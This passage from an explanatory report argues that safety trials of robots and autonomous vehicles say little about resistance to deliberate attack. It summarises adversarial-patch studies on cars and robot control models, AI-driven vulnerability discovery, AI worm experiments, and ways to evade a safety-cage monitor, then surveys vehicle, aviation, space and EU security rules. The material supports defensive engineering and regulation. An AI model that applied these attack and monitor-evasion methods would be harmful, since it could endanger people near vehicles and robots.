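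The example probably exaggerates how much of a fleet one attacker could reach. An attack over Bluetooth has to start near a robot, and Laflamme tested the spread of his attack on only two robots in one room. Internet services can give much wider access. Another researcher found that he could use a certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum to command others through the company's cloud service. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours he saw the serial numbers of about 674,000 devices whose replies suggested they had the same command feature.

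A faulty update can also disable every vehicle that receives it, even without an attacker. A careful manufacturer limits that risk by sending the update to 50 vehicles first and watching them for a week. This would not reveal a security flaw, because the 50 vehicles would behave normally until somebody attacked them.

### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose that the fleet of 10,000 has run for five years without an attack, a total of 50,000 vehicle-years. If attacks struck each vehicle independently, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 3/50,000, or 0.006%, per vehicle per year. But with a shared flaw, all the vehicles are exposed together, so the record contains only five trials. If the yearly chance of a fleet-wide attack is q, the chance of five quiet years is:

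(1 − q)⁵

The probability of five years without an attack stays above 5% until the yearly probability of an attack, q, reaches about 45%. Five years without an attack are therefore consistent with an almost even chance of one in the sixth. Adding vehicles would make the safety record more informative, but would add little evidence about a flaw they all share.

Even this calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but attacks may be getting easier. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI tool to find 38 vulnerabilities in a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, which they say would previously have taken months of specialist work. Some of the flaws affected at least 267 connected mowers, not just the one tested.

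*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that an AI agent's attacks succeeded 75% of the time on the mower and 79% on a Unitree humanoid when neither had extra protection. With the researchers' own defence product installed, the rates fell to 8% and 14%. Both results help to sell the product, so they need independent confirmation. The tests also covered just two robots, and a high success rate in a test doesn't show that criminals are attempting such attacks.

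Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one device to another, could remove the need to attack each robot separately. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in experiments that small AI models could spread this way across television boxes and smart ovens. Giuseppe Serio of Upstream, a vehicle security company, noted in Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* that the models were slow, needed a lot of computing resources and ran under simplified conditions, and that nobody had yet demonstrated such a worm spreading between devices in the real world. The experiments did not involve taking control of a car's brakes or a robot's motors.

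### How much checking is proportionate?

Even if accidents outnumber attacks by a thousand to one, that justifies spending most of the effort on accidents, but not skipping security checks entirely. A team that has spent a year testing how its system stops will probably learn more from a first week of security testing than from another week of stopping tests.

The size of the fleet also affects whether security testing is worthwhile. A three-week attempt to forge the delivery vehicle's commands takes just as long whether the manufacturer has sold ten vehicles or 10,000. Finding a flaw before sale avoids repairs afterward, which vary more in effort. SharkNinja, the maker of the Shark vacuums, fixed its flaw on the cloud side in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything, while Fiat Chrysler had to arrange updates for 1.4 million vehicles.

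A short list of past attacks is not a good enough reason to skip penetration testing on 10,000 connected vehicles working among people, though skipping it may be a sensible way to save time on three prototypes in a locked laboratory with no outside connection.

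## Why does passing safety tests not show resistance to attack?

The delivery vehicle still needs a penetration test, even though it has stopped for a dummy thousands of times. Those trials are good evidence about accidents because they sample the conditions that chance is likely to produce. An attacker, however, chooses the conditions and can look for the worst ones, so the trials are poor evidence about attacks.

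### Three thousand stops without a failure

Suppose the vehicle stops in time in all of 3,000 trials. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the chance of failure in one trial is p and the trials are independent, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record a 5% event:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

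Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/N

For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%. By the same rule, a fleet would need three million accident-free hours to show a rate below one accident per million hours.

The rule assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions the vehicle will meet at work. Zhang and colleagues point out that test data usually doesn't fully represent future data. If the trials include half as many kneeling people as the night shift does, the bound will be somewhat too low. An attacker violates the assumption of random draws much more severely.

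Suppose the detector always misses a person kneeling in front of a certain striped banner, and this scene occurs by chance in one of every 10,000 encounters. The true failure rate is 0.01%, well within the bound. The chance that 3,000 random trials never include the scene is 0.9999^3,000, or 74%, so most test programmes of this size would find nothing wrong. A dismissed employee who has noticed the fault then hangs the banner behind the spot where mechanics kneel to work. The vehicle now fails every time at that spot, even though nobody has altered it.

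The overall failure rate, R, depends on how often each scene s occurs, f(s), and how likely the vehicle is to fail in it, p(s):

R = Σ f(s) × p(s)

Random trials estimate this sum. The attacker leaves p(s), the chance of failure in each scene, unchanged and alters f(s), how often each scene occurs, so that the system always faces the scene where it is most likely to fail. The average can be low even if failure in that scene is very likely.

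Increasing the number of trials to 30,000 would raise the probability of including the banner scene to about 95%. But adding trials would not help find scenes that chance almost never produces, such as one with a pattern that someone has computed to confuse the detector. A colour pattern of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 adjustable values, so random patterns would cover almost none of the possibilities.

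Attackers have better methods than trying patterns at random. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, searched for a pattern of this size that would make robot arms fail at their tasks. At each step, they nudged every value in the pattern up or down at random, ran the task in simulation once with that change and once with the opposite change, and moved the pattern towards whichever version made the robot do worse. They didn't need to see inside the model that controlled the robot. The search ran 500 steps for each combination of model and task, and took about a week on one graphics processor.

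Counting security tests in the same way doesn't solve the problem. If the vehicle rejects 3,000 forged commands, the rule of three implies that at most 0.1% of that tester's forgeries would succeed. But an attacker needs only one forgery that works, and will not draw it from the tester's collection.

### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often protect against a failed component by adding a second one. Suppose the delivery vehicle has a laser scanner as well as its camera, and either can trigger a stop. In an illustrative calculation, each channel fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

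1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now add one attack per million hours, which defeats both channels half the time:

1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 50 in 100 million

The joint failure rate is now about 51 in 100 million. The attack is 100 times rarer than a fault in either channel, yet it causes 50 of every 51 joint failures.

Adding a third independent channel would barely reduce the total failure rate. It would cut the rate of joint failure by chance to one in a trillion, but if the attack defeated all three channels half the time, the total would only fall from 51 to 50 in 100 million. Making it harder for one attack to defeat both of the original two channels would help far more. If the attack defeated both only 1% of the time, the total would be two in 100 million.

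The two channels may share a power supply, an internal network or a software update. Safety engineers look for such shared parts because an accident can disable them too. But they can often dismiss the possibility that two unconnected parts will break by accident in the same minute, whereas an attacker can make both fail together.

The simulations in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) show how much a second channel's independence matters. The researchers tested OpenPilot, software that steers and controls the speed of a car while a human driver supervises. They ran 120 simulations per type of attack, ten for each combination of six traffic scenarios and two starting distances. Without an attack or any added safety measures, 12 of 120 runs ended in a crash. One type of attack made the software overestimate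 the distance to the car in front, and all 120 runs ended in an accident.

They then added automatic emergency braking, which prevented 19% of the accidents when it used the same corrupted distance as the rest of the software and all of them when it had its own source of data. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker could not tamper with the second source, so the result shows the benefit of a secure independent sensor, not of any second sensor. They also inserted the errors directly into the software, using sizes measured in earlier studies, instead of showing the camera a printed patch.

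Even a secure second channel protects only against failures it can detect. When the attack affected steering, emergency braking prevented 41% of accidents with independent data and 40% with corrupted data.

Safety measures can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues attacked distance and steering together, an attentive driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but a driver combined with emergency braking and a limiter that blocks extreme commands prevented only about half. They attribute the drop to the brake, which overrides the driver. But their results suggest the limiter is responsible, because the driver and limiter without the brake prevented even fewer accidents, 38%.

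Cars can also share what their sensors detect, which gives attackers another way to feed them false data. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attacker who shifts the reported position of another vehicle. Shifting that position into the victim's lane made the victim brake on 9 of 12 clear roads and cut its speed by about half within a second. Shifting a stopped vehicle's reported position out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was a tenth of a second from a collision.

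The researchers' own defence detected the attack in all 22 runs. With so few trials, the true share of missed attacks could be as high as 13%. That bound applies only to repeats of the same attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for a shift in position that it doesn't detect.

### Ten thousand small changes

An adversarial example is an input deliberately created to make a learned component give the wrong answer. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar definition. The change to the input can be very small, and a classifier much simpler than the pedestrian detector shows why.

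This classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the total score is above a threshold, it reports a person. The picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is 0.01. Someone now makes each pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, e. The score shifts by:

Σ wᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ is either +e or −e

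If the signs are random, as in camera noise, the changes mostly cancel. The shift is zero on average, and its standard deviation is e times the Euclidean norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖w‖₂ = √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1

So the typical random shift is about e. An attacker who wants to lower the score gives every change the opposite sign to its weight, so that nothing cancels. The size of the shift is then e times the sum of the absolute weights, known as the L1 norm:

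‖w‖₁ = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

The chosen changes shift the score by 100e, a hundred times as much as the random ones, though no pixel changes by more than before.

Suppose e, the change to each pixel, is 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps between black and white in a digital picture. If a person's score is 0.5 above the threshold, random noise would have to shift it by 50 standard deviations for the detector to miss them, which will practically never happen. The attacker's changes shift the score by 1, twice what she needs. A detector could therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail the first time an attacker chose the noise. If the weights are equal, her advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of pixels, or a factor of 1,000 for a picture with a million pixels.

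Although the real detector is not linear, most neural networks respond roughly linearly to very small changes, and an attacker can recalculate the best direction after each small step. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can estimate the direction from the system's responses, as Yang and colleagues did.

Research on checking learned components in cars once paid much less attention to deliberate attacks than to accidental changes. Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on verifying and validating safety-critical systems that use machine learning. Robustness appeared as a challenge in four of the papers, and attacks in one. In 2017, they surveyed 49 practitioners, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. Twenty-nine of the practitioners called robustness extremely important, more than for any other challenge. Attacks seemed slightly less urgent than the other challenges,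 but 11 people gave no rating.

In the researchers' workshops with the Swedish car industry, participants wanted a robust detector to cope with dusk, rain and sun glare, which engineers can photograph and add to a test set. The review mentions one proposal that suits attacks better, judging a classifier by its maximum error instead of its average error. But the maximum is hard to find, because it may occur on a picture that nobody has taken.

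### A guarantee against small changes

Engineers can sometimes prove that no small change to a picture will alter a classifier's answer, instead of searching for the worst picture. This is called certified robustness. One way to get it is randomised smoothing, in which a program adds different random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer. Then no change to the original picture can alter the smoothed answer if its length is less than the radius:

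r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normal variable has a 99% chance of being less than 2.33 standard deviations above its average. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula is easiest to understand for a classifier with a flat boundary between "person" and "no person", like the linear one. If 99% of the noisy copies land on the "person" side, the original picture is 2.33σ from the boundary, and an attacker has to push it that far to change the majority. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, shows that the flat boundary is the worst case, so a boundary of any other shape requires at least as large a push.

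Engineers have to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies, and the 3/N rule is valid here. If 300 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99% with 95% confidence. The attacker cannot bias this estimate by choosing the noise, because the program draws it after she submits the picture. However, the method takes a lot of computing power. To certify ten pictures a second, the delivery vehicle would have to run its detector 3,000 times a second.

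A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by e makes a change of length 100e, so the certificate covers changes of up to 0.0116 per pixel. That would be enough to stop the attack on the linear classifier. But turning just two pixels from black to white makes a change of length √2, or about 1.41, which is outside the certificate, and a sticker on a cardboard box might cover hundreds of pixels.

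Certificates like this one therefore leave out most physical changes, including patches, unusual clothing and a banner behind a kneeling mechanic. They also don't cover the laser scanner or the software around the model, so an attacker who can forge a start command doesn't need to change the picture. A certificate doesn't show that the model's answer is right, either. If the detector consistently classifies a kneeling person as shelving under noise, the program will certify that wrong answer.

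### Exact rules and false inputs

Engineers can often check every case for a model-based component. The delivery vehicle's planner, for example, must command a stop whenever the detector reports a person within four metres. Model checking can prove that it always does, so no attacker can find a case that the proof missed.

But the proof shows only that the planner behaves correctly if its inputs meet certain assumptions. One assumption might be that the detector's reports are true and no more than a tenth of a second old, and another that only the supervisor can release a stopped vehicle. An attacker can make the first false by hiding a person from the camera, or the second by forging a release command. The proof is still valid when this happens, but it no longer applies to that vehicle.

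The emergency brake in Chen and colleagues' simulations calculates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the car in front by the speed at which the gap is closing. It starts braking when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's own speed, in metres per second, divided by 3.8, and brakes fully when it falls below that speed divided by 9.8. When a car is travelling at 50 miles per hour (22.4 metres per second), 18 metres behind one travelling at 30 miles per hour, Chen and colleagues' attack adds 38 metres to the distance the brake uses.

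| | True distance | Attacked distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car in front | 18 m | 56 m |
| Closing speed | 8.9 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| Time to collision | 2.0 s | 6.3 s |
| Braking starts below | 5.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Full braking below | 2.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Result | Full braking | No braking |

The brake follows its rule in both columns, so no amount of checking the rule would reveal the problem.

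Accidents falsify assumptions too, for example when mud covers a camera. Engineers can estimate how often that will happen, but they can't do the same for an attacker's decision. A better approach is to prove properties that need fewer assumptions. If removing a physical key from the chassis disconnected the motor, engineers could show that the vehicle would not drive at a mechanic who had the key in his pocket, whatever commands arrived by radio.

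Borg and colleagues favour a related design called a safety cage. A monitor compares the learned component's input with its training data. When the two differ too much, the monitor switches control to a simpler system without machine learning, which engineers can check by traditional methods. This is a sensible precaution against snow or an unusual vehicle. But an attacker can search for a pattern that causes the learned component to make a mistake and is still close enough to the training data for the monitor to accept. The attacker can also keep showing the vehicle unfamiliar images, so that it repeatedly falls back to the simpler system and does no useful work.

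### From a fooled detector to a failed system

A vehicle may still avoid hitting a person when an attack fools its detector, because its cameras capture the person in many successive pictures, it combines information from several sensors, and it may brake for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues note that errors in a machine learning system can grow or disappear as they pass from one component to the next. Researchers therefore need to test attacks on the whole system, but according to *AD²* (2026), most earlier research on driving tested one module at a time.

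#### Stop signs

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful physical attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition. It showed that such attacks could work outside the laboratory, but not how often they would succeed.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, compared how attacks affect object detectors with how they affect a complete driving system. They printed stop signs with patterns from earlier research and filmed them from distances of up to 45 metres. The attacks succeeded between 5% and 71% of the time, depending on the pattern and the detector. They then fed these success rates into a simulation of a complete driving system, with ten runs at each of three speeds, and the car never ran a stop sign. The patterns worked best at long range, and by the time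 the car had to brake, the system had already detected the sign and was tracking it.

Engineers would be wrong to take this result as proof that their car was safe from such attacks. The patterns had been designed to fool the detector. When the researchers redesigned them to attack the whole system, taking account of how large the sign looks at the distances where the car must decide to brake, the rate of violations rose from zero by around 70%, which must mean percentage points.

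Some of the same researchers then tested attacks on cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four popular car models, using patterns they had developed on publicly available detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two evidently worked every time, since the overall success rate was 6.67%, or two out of 30. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

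The researchers think that memory explains much of the difference. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they pass it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas one who wants to fake a sign only has to succeed once. If there are 20 such moments and the outcomes are independent, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment has only a 12% chance (0.9^20) of hiding it throughout. An attack with a 10% chance of faking a sign at each moment has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

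The same design makes one attack harder and another easier. If the delivery vehicle kept every person it detected in memory until it had passed them, an attacker would struggle to hide a mechanic from it, but could stop it with a brief false detection.

Simpler systems are easier to defeat. In a simulation described in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car travelling at 85 km/h braked once its detector was confident enough that it had seen a stop sign. The car stopped at a normal sign but drove past an altered one.

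#### Pedestrians with flowers on their shirts

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make a simulated car stop for a sign that wasn't there. They hid a computed pattern in a picture of a red camellia and printed it on pedestrians' T-shirts, either whole on one person or half each on two. The pedestrians stood still or walked along the pavement at the car's speed. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times and counted full stops that the car made because it had detected a stop sign:

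| Shirts | One pedestrian, still or walking | Two pedestrians, standing still | Two pedestrians, walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camellia with computed pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Plain camellia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| No picture | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With one pedestrian, the car's software reported more stop signs, but the car never stopped for them. Two walking pedestrians kept the picture in view for longer, and the car stopped five times. This difference is probably not due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03).

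The evidence that the computed pattern mattered is much weaker. The pattern stopped the car five times and the plain flower three times, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.65). The pattern had worked 33% of the time on the detector the researchers used to create it, compared with less than 1% for the plain flower, but that advantage may not have carried over to the car. People also wear shirts with red flowers without intending an attack, so this may be a robustness fault that an ordinary test could have found. The researchers also ran the test at an intersection where they had removed a real stop sign, and the car's software reported some stop signs there even with nobody in sight.

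#### Robot control models

Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. There is no separate tracker or planner to correct the model's errors, so an attack that causes an error in the model is likely to make the robot move incorrectly.

Yang and colleagues put their pattern on a ball with a radius of three centimetres and placed it at random within the robot's view. They tested Pi0 and RDT on 13 tasks that the models normally did well, with ten runs per task. The ball reduced average success rates by 31 to 40%. In harder scenes, with random lighting and irrelevant objects, only about 2% of attempts succeeded, although the clutter itself presumably caused some of those failures. The researchers also tried the ball on a real two-armed robot and report that 81 to 82% of the effect transferred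 from simulation.

An attacker can make a robot fail after seeing only the start of its task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a patch using only the first 40 pictures of tasks that could last for hundreds of steps, then left it in place for the rest of the task. In simulation, robots controlled by the model OpenVLA failed in 72 to 90% of runs, depending on the type of task, compared with 46 to 62% for earlier attacks under the same restriction. With only ten pictures, the failure rate ranged from 33 to 83%. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they used information from inside the model, so their attacker would need a copy of it or something similar.

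*When Alignment Fails* (2025) reports failure rates above 60% for every category of attack it covers, including changes to the robot's written instructions. It also describes these models as far from reliable in the real world even without an attack.

In all three studies, failure means the robot did not complete its task. A robot that misses a cup has a performance problem, which becomes a safety problem if the arm swings towards someone. Task success rates don't show how often that would happen.

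These experiments used different systems and measures of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But attacks seem to be much less effective when the system uses tracking, memory and planning between detecting an object and braking, unless the attacker designs for the whole system. The delivery vehicle has a separate planner, so a patch that fools its detector may not cause an accident.

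### Results that expire overnight

Last year's stopping trials still count as long as the system's design and use stay the same. Safety results can go out of date when brakes wear, staff move the warehouse shelves, or more people join the night shift. Without such changes, engineers can add new trials to old ones, so another 3,000 stops without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%.

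A security result also depends on what attackers know, which can change even if the vehicle doesn't. Suppose a penetration tester spends three weeks on the emergency stop and finds no way to forge a command. A researcher then publishes a flaw in the radio software, with instructions for exploiting it. The tester's report may have been accurate when he signed it, but anyone who reads the instructions can now forge a command.

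The 2023 stop-sign experiments show the same problem within one paper. The driving system would have scored perfectly on a test of every attack the researchers had reproduced, but that result would no longer have held once they redesigned the patterns. The tests on commercial cars have the same limit, because they measured resistance to attacks that researchers had already published.

Fixing a security flaw can also mean repeating safety tests. If an update changes only how the radio checks commands, engineers may be able to show that the braking results still hold. But if it also delays the emergency stop by half a second, a vehicle moving at two metres per second will travel another metre before it starts to brake.

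## What do standards and laws require to be checked?

In 2019, engineers who needed to show that software for a car or an aircraft was safe could follow long-established standards, but they had much less to follow for security. Several of the main security rules appeared only after Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues closed their survey on 20 June that year.

A standard is a set of requirements that experts from industry and government have agreed on. Following one is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A regulation binds everyone within its scope, and an authority can keep a product off the market if its maker doesn't comply.

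### One headlamp, three standards

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deal with different dangers in road vehicles. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers harm from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in preliminary form in 2019 and in full in 2022, covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a scene is beyond a sensor's capabilities. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers cyberattacks.

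A headlamp example from the annex of the draft security standard shows how they differ. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) uses it to explain the draft. In the example, the high beam dips automatically when a camera detects an oncoming car. Requests to switch the lamp on or off travel over the car's internal network. A gateway connects this network to the navigation unit, which has Bluetooth and a mobile connection.

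ISO 26262 applies if a corroded switch turns the headlamp off at night. ISO 21448 applies if the camera mistakes a reflective sign for an oncoming car and dips the beam on a dark road, because every part is working as designed. ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone gains access to the car over Bluetooth and forges a message to turn the headlamp off.

A maker can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. Adding a second switch protects against corrosion in the first, but a forged message will still operate both. Authenticating every message stops the forgery, but it doesn't fix a camera system's failure to distinguish a sign from a car.

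The standards also rate danger differently. Under ISO 26262, engineers score a hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, up to 3). A table in the standard assigns a level to each combination, which amounts to adding the scores. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

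A fault that could kill and that nobody could control scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 (level D) if the dangerous situation is common, and 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 (level A) if it is very rare. The lower level is reasonable for a random fault, which will seldom coincide with a rare situation. But an attacker can wait for that situation or create it, like the employee who hangs a banner behind a kneeling mechanic. So a low rating under ISO 26262 is weak evidence that an attack would be unlikely to hurt anyone.

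Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker could damage, describe how the damage could happen, and rate its impact on safety, money, operation and privacy. They then judge how easy each route of attack would be, rather than how often the situation occurs by chance. In the headlamp example, the light going out unexpectedly at night has a major impact on safety, while being unable to switch it on has a moderate one. The draft that Dantas and colleagues describe also covers testing the finished system, responding to attacks after sale and disposing of the vehicle securely.

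### Permission to sell a car

UN Regulation 155 makes security a condition of selling cars in the countries that apply it. Its original text dates from 22 January 2021, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*. The EU's annexes on vehicle safety, published on EUR-Lex, made the regulation compulsory in two steps. From 6 July 2022, authorities had to refuse approval to new types of car, bus and lorry that didn't comply. From 7 July 2024, they also had to refuse to register any new vehicle that didn't comply. The annexes cover about 100 subjects, from seat belts to tyres, and only one is protection against cyberattacks.

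In Great Britain, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States is not a party to the underlying UN agreement.

The maker first needs a certificate for its security management, and then approval for each type of vehicle. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out the evidence for both:

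- For the certificate, the maker shows that it has processes for finding risks, testing vehicles, and detecting and responding to attacks. These must cover vehicles until the last one goes out of use. The certificate lasts for up to three years.
- For each type of vehicle, the maker assesses the risks, installs defences and tests them before applying for approval.
- The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the defences on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.
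- After approval, the maker reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work.

The authority must refuse approval if the maker has not done "appropriate and sufficient testing". The regulation doesn't define how much testing is enough or require a particular technique, such as penetration testing. Security results go out of date, and the yearly reports partly address this because the authority can withdraw the certificate if a report is inadequate.

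The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says the British authority's approach is based on audits, including interviews with the people involved. It also says the regulation's requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434. However, the regulation doesn't require makers to use that standard. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434, along with ISO 26262 and the preliminary ISO 21448, in a footnote on what assessors should know. A maker can therefore win approval using other methods, and following ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't by itself give it approval to sell its cars.

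Only vehicle makers can obtain this approval. They must manage the risks from their suppliers, and they usually do this by putting security requirements into contracts. A supplier of radio modules might therefore receive different requirements from each vehicle maker it serves.

The regulation's list of threats covers attacks on the delivery vehicle's emergency stop well, although the regulation is for road vehicles and wouldn't apply in a warehouse. The list includes staff who abuse their access, forged or replayed messages, and tampering with remote controls. It covers attacks on the pedestrian detector less well. It includes interference with sensors but doesn't name poisoned training data or pictures designed to fool a model. Makers must also consider any other relevant risk, so a knowledgeable assessor could still raise these attacks. However, the regulation defines cyber security as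 protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a carmaker might argue that a patterned sign beside the road is not such a component.

Another gap concerns vehicles that one company builds and another converts, such as a van that becomes an ambulance. UN working groups were still discussing amendments for such vehicles in early 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Aircraft

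DO-178C, the 2011 aviation software standard whose severity scale the 2019 survey used, mainly covers correctness and robustness. Regulators accept it as a way to meet their certification rules. Engineers assign software to one of five levels according to the worst effect of a failure, with 71 objectives at the strictest level and none at the most lenient. They trace tests to requirements, test abnormal inputs, and look for code that no test has exercised.

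DO-326A, published in 2014, covers deliberate electronic interference that could make an aircraft unsafe. Suppose an aircraft receives changes to its flight plan by radio. Its software could satisfy DO-178C by rejecting every garbled message and processing every valid one as specified, but still accept a well-formed plan from an impostor. The security analysis in DO-326A is meant to find that weakness, but it would not reveal an arithmetic error in the code that calculates the new route.

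Aviation engineers therefore did have a security standard in 2019, but obligations came later. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added security to its certification rules for new designs of large aircraft, effective January 2021.

Learned components cause a different problem, because engineers can't trace each parameter in a neural network to a requirement. EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. This non-binding guidance calls for evidence about the training data and the model's performance on new data, and for an analysis of security risks specific to machine learning.

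### Spacecraft

NASA issued its first protection standard for spacecraft in October 2019, four months after the survey closed. A NASA memo from February 2019 had already described threats to civil missions, including cases in which spacecraft lost the GPS signals they needed. NASA doesn't class spacecraft as IT systems, so its requirements for IT projects don't apply to them.

The standard contains six requirements under three objectives: keeping control of the spacecraft's commands, surviving interference with navigation and timing, and detecting and reporting unexplained interference. One requirement is to encrypt commands sent from the ground. NASA later made the standard compulsory for projects that had started after 1 February 2019. Teams on older projects had to agree with the agency's chief engineer on which requirements to adopt.

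In *NASA Cybersecurity* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how three projects applied the standard. The projects were the Orion crew capsule, a power and propulsion module for a planned station in lunar orbit, and the SPHEREx space telescope. GAO chose projects at different stages, so its findings may not hold for the other 31 major projects NASA was developing.

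All three projects had security requirements that met the applicable objectives, and their contracts required the contractors to demonstrate that they had met these requirements. But the auditors compared documents, and it was too early to know the results of the security tests. The audit also provides little evidence that the standard changed anything. All three had started before NASA issued it, and officials on Orion and the lunar module said they had compared their existing plans with the standard and found that the plans already agreed with it.

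The audit may help to explain why some respondents left the security box blank in the 2019 survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues. Respondents named "Orion" as one of their coding standards. If this meant the spacecraft, at least one respondent knew of a project that was already planning security measures. An Orion designer could have left the box blank because someone else was responsible for those measures.

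Despite the contracts, NASA's independent verification team found that the contractor had not addressed every security requirement in the software design for Artemis I, Orion's first flight with NASA's new rocket. NASA resolved some of these problems and accepted the risk of others. The verification team was comfortable with those decisions because the flight carried no crew.

In 2023, NASA also published a more detailed guide to space security, but projects don't have to follow it. GAO recommended that NASA set dates for making the essential parts compulsory. NASA agreed to keep improving its rules but refused to set dates, and its chief information officer called a single set of essential controls for all spacecraft "not feasible", according to FedScoop's *NASA balks on timeline to incorporate cyber into spacecraft acquisition policies*. Caution is reasonable because if a new security measure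 locks operators out of a spacecraft, usually nobody can reach it to repair it. GAO still lists the recommendation as open. A bill described in *NASA science mission spacecraft are at risk from hackers*, an article on Space.com, would give NASA 270 days to update its purchasing rules.

A second audit looked at four systems from two major projects, according to CDO Magazine (2025). GAO found that NASA had at least partly carried out all seven steps of the government's procedure for managing cyber risks, but had not assessed risks across the whole agency. In 2026, GAO still listed such an assessment among its priority recommendations.

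### The warehouse vehicle

Industrial robot arms have their own safety standard, ISO 10218. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 one, added security requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot unsafe. The delivery vehicle has no arm, so other standards cover its design in more detail. Two EU laws would apply to a maker who sold it in Europe.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace an older safety directive in January 2027. It will be the first EU machinery law whose safety requirements explicitly cover deliberate attacks. Makers will have to design control systems that withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and protect safety-critical software from accidental or deliberate corruption.

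The Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. Makers must assess the security risks, sell products without known exploitable flaws, test security regularly and provide updates. Since September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most of the other duties start in December 2027. For most products, makers can assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. Cars and certified aircraft are exempt because they have their own security rules. The act's closing chapter, reprinted by Prighter, also adds protection against cyberattacks to the approval requirements for motorcycles and similar vehicles.

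The two laws overlap only partly. A weakness that lets someone forge a start command while a mechanic has his arm under the chassis breaches both. Forged stop commands that halt deliveries may endanger nobody, so the Machinery Regulation may hardly cover them. The Cyber Resilience Act still applies, because it protects a product's availability as well as its safety.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

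Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers three of the properties in the 2019 survey, although it uses "accuracy" for part of what the survey called performance. Makers of high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example by having a backup. Cybersecurity means resisting people who try to change how the system behaves.

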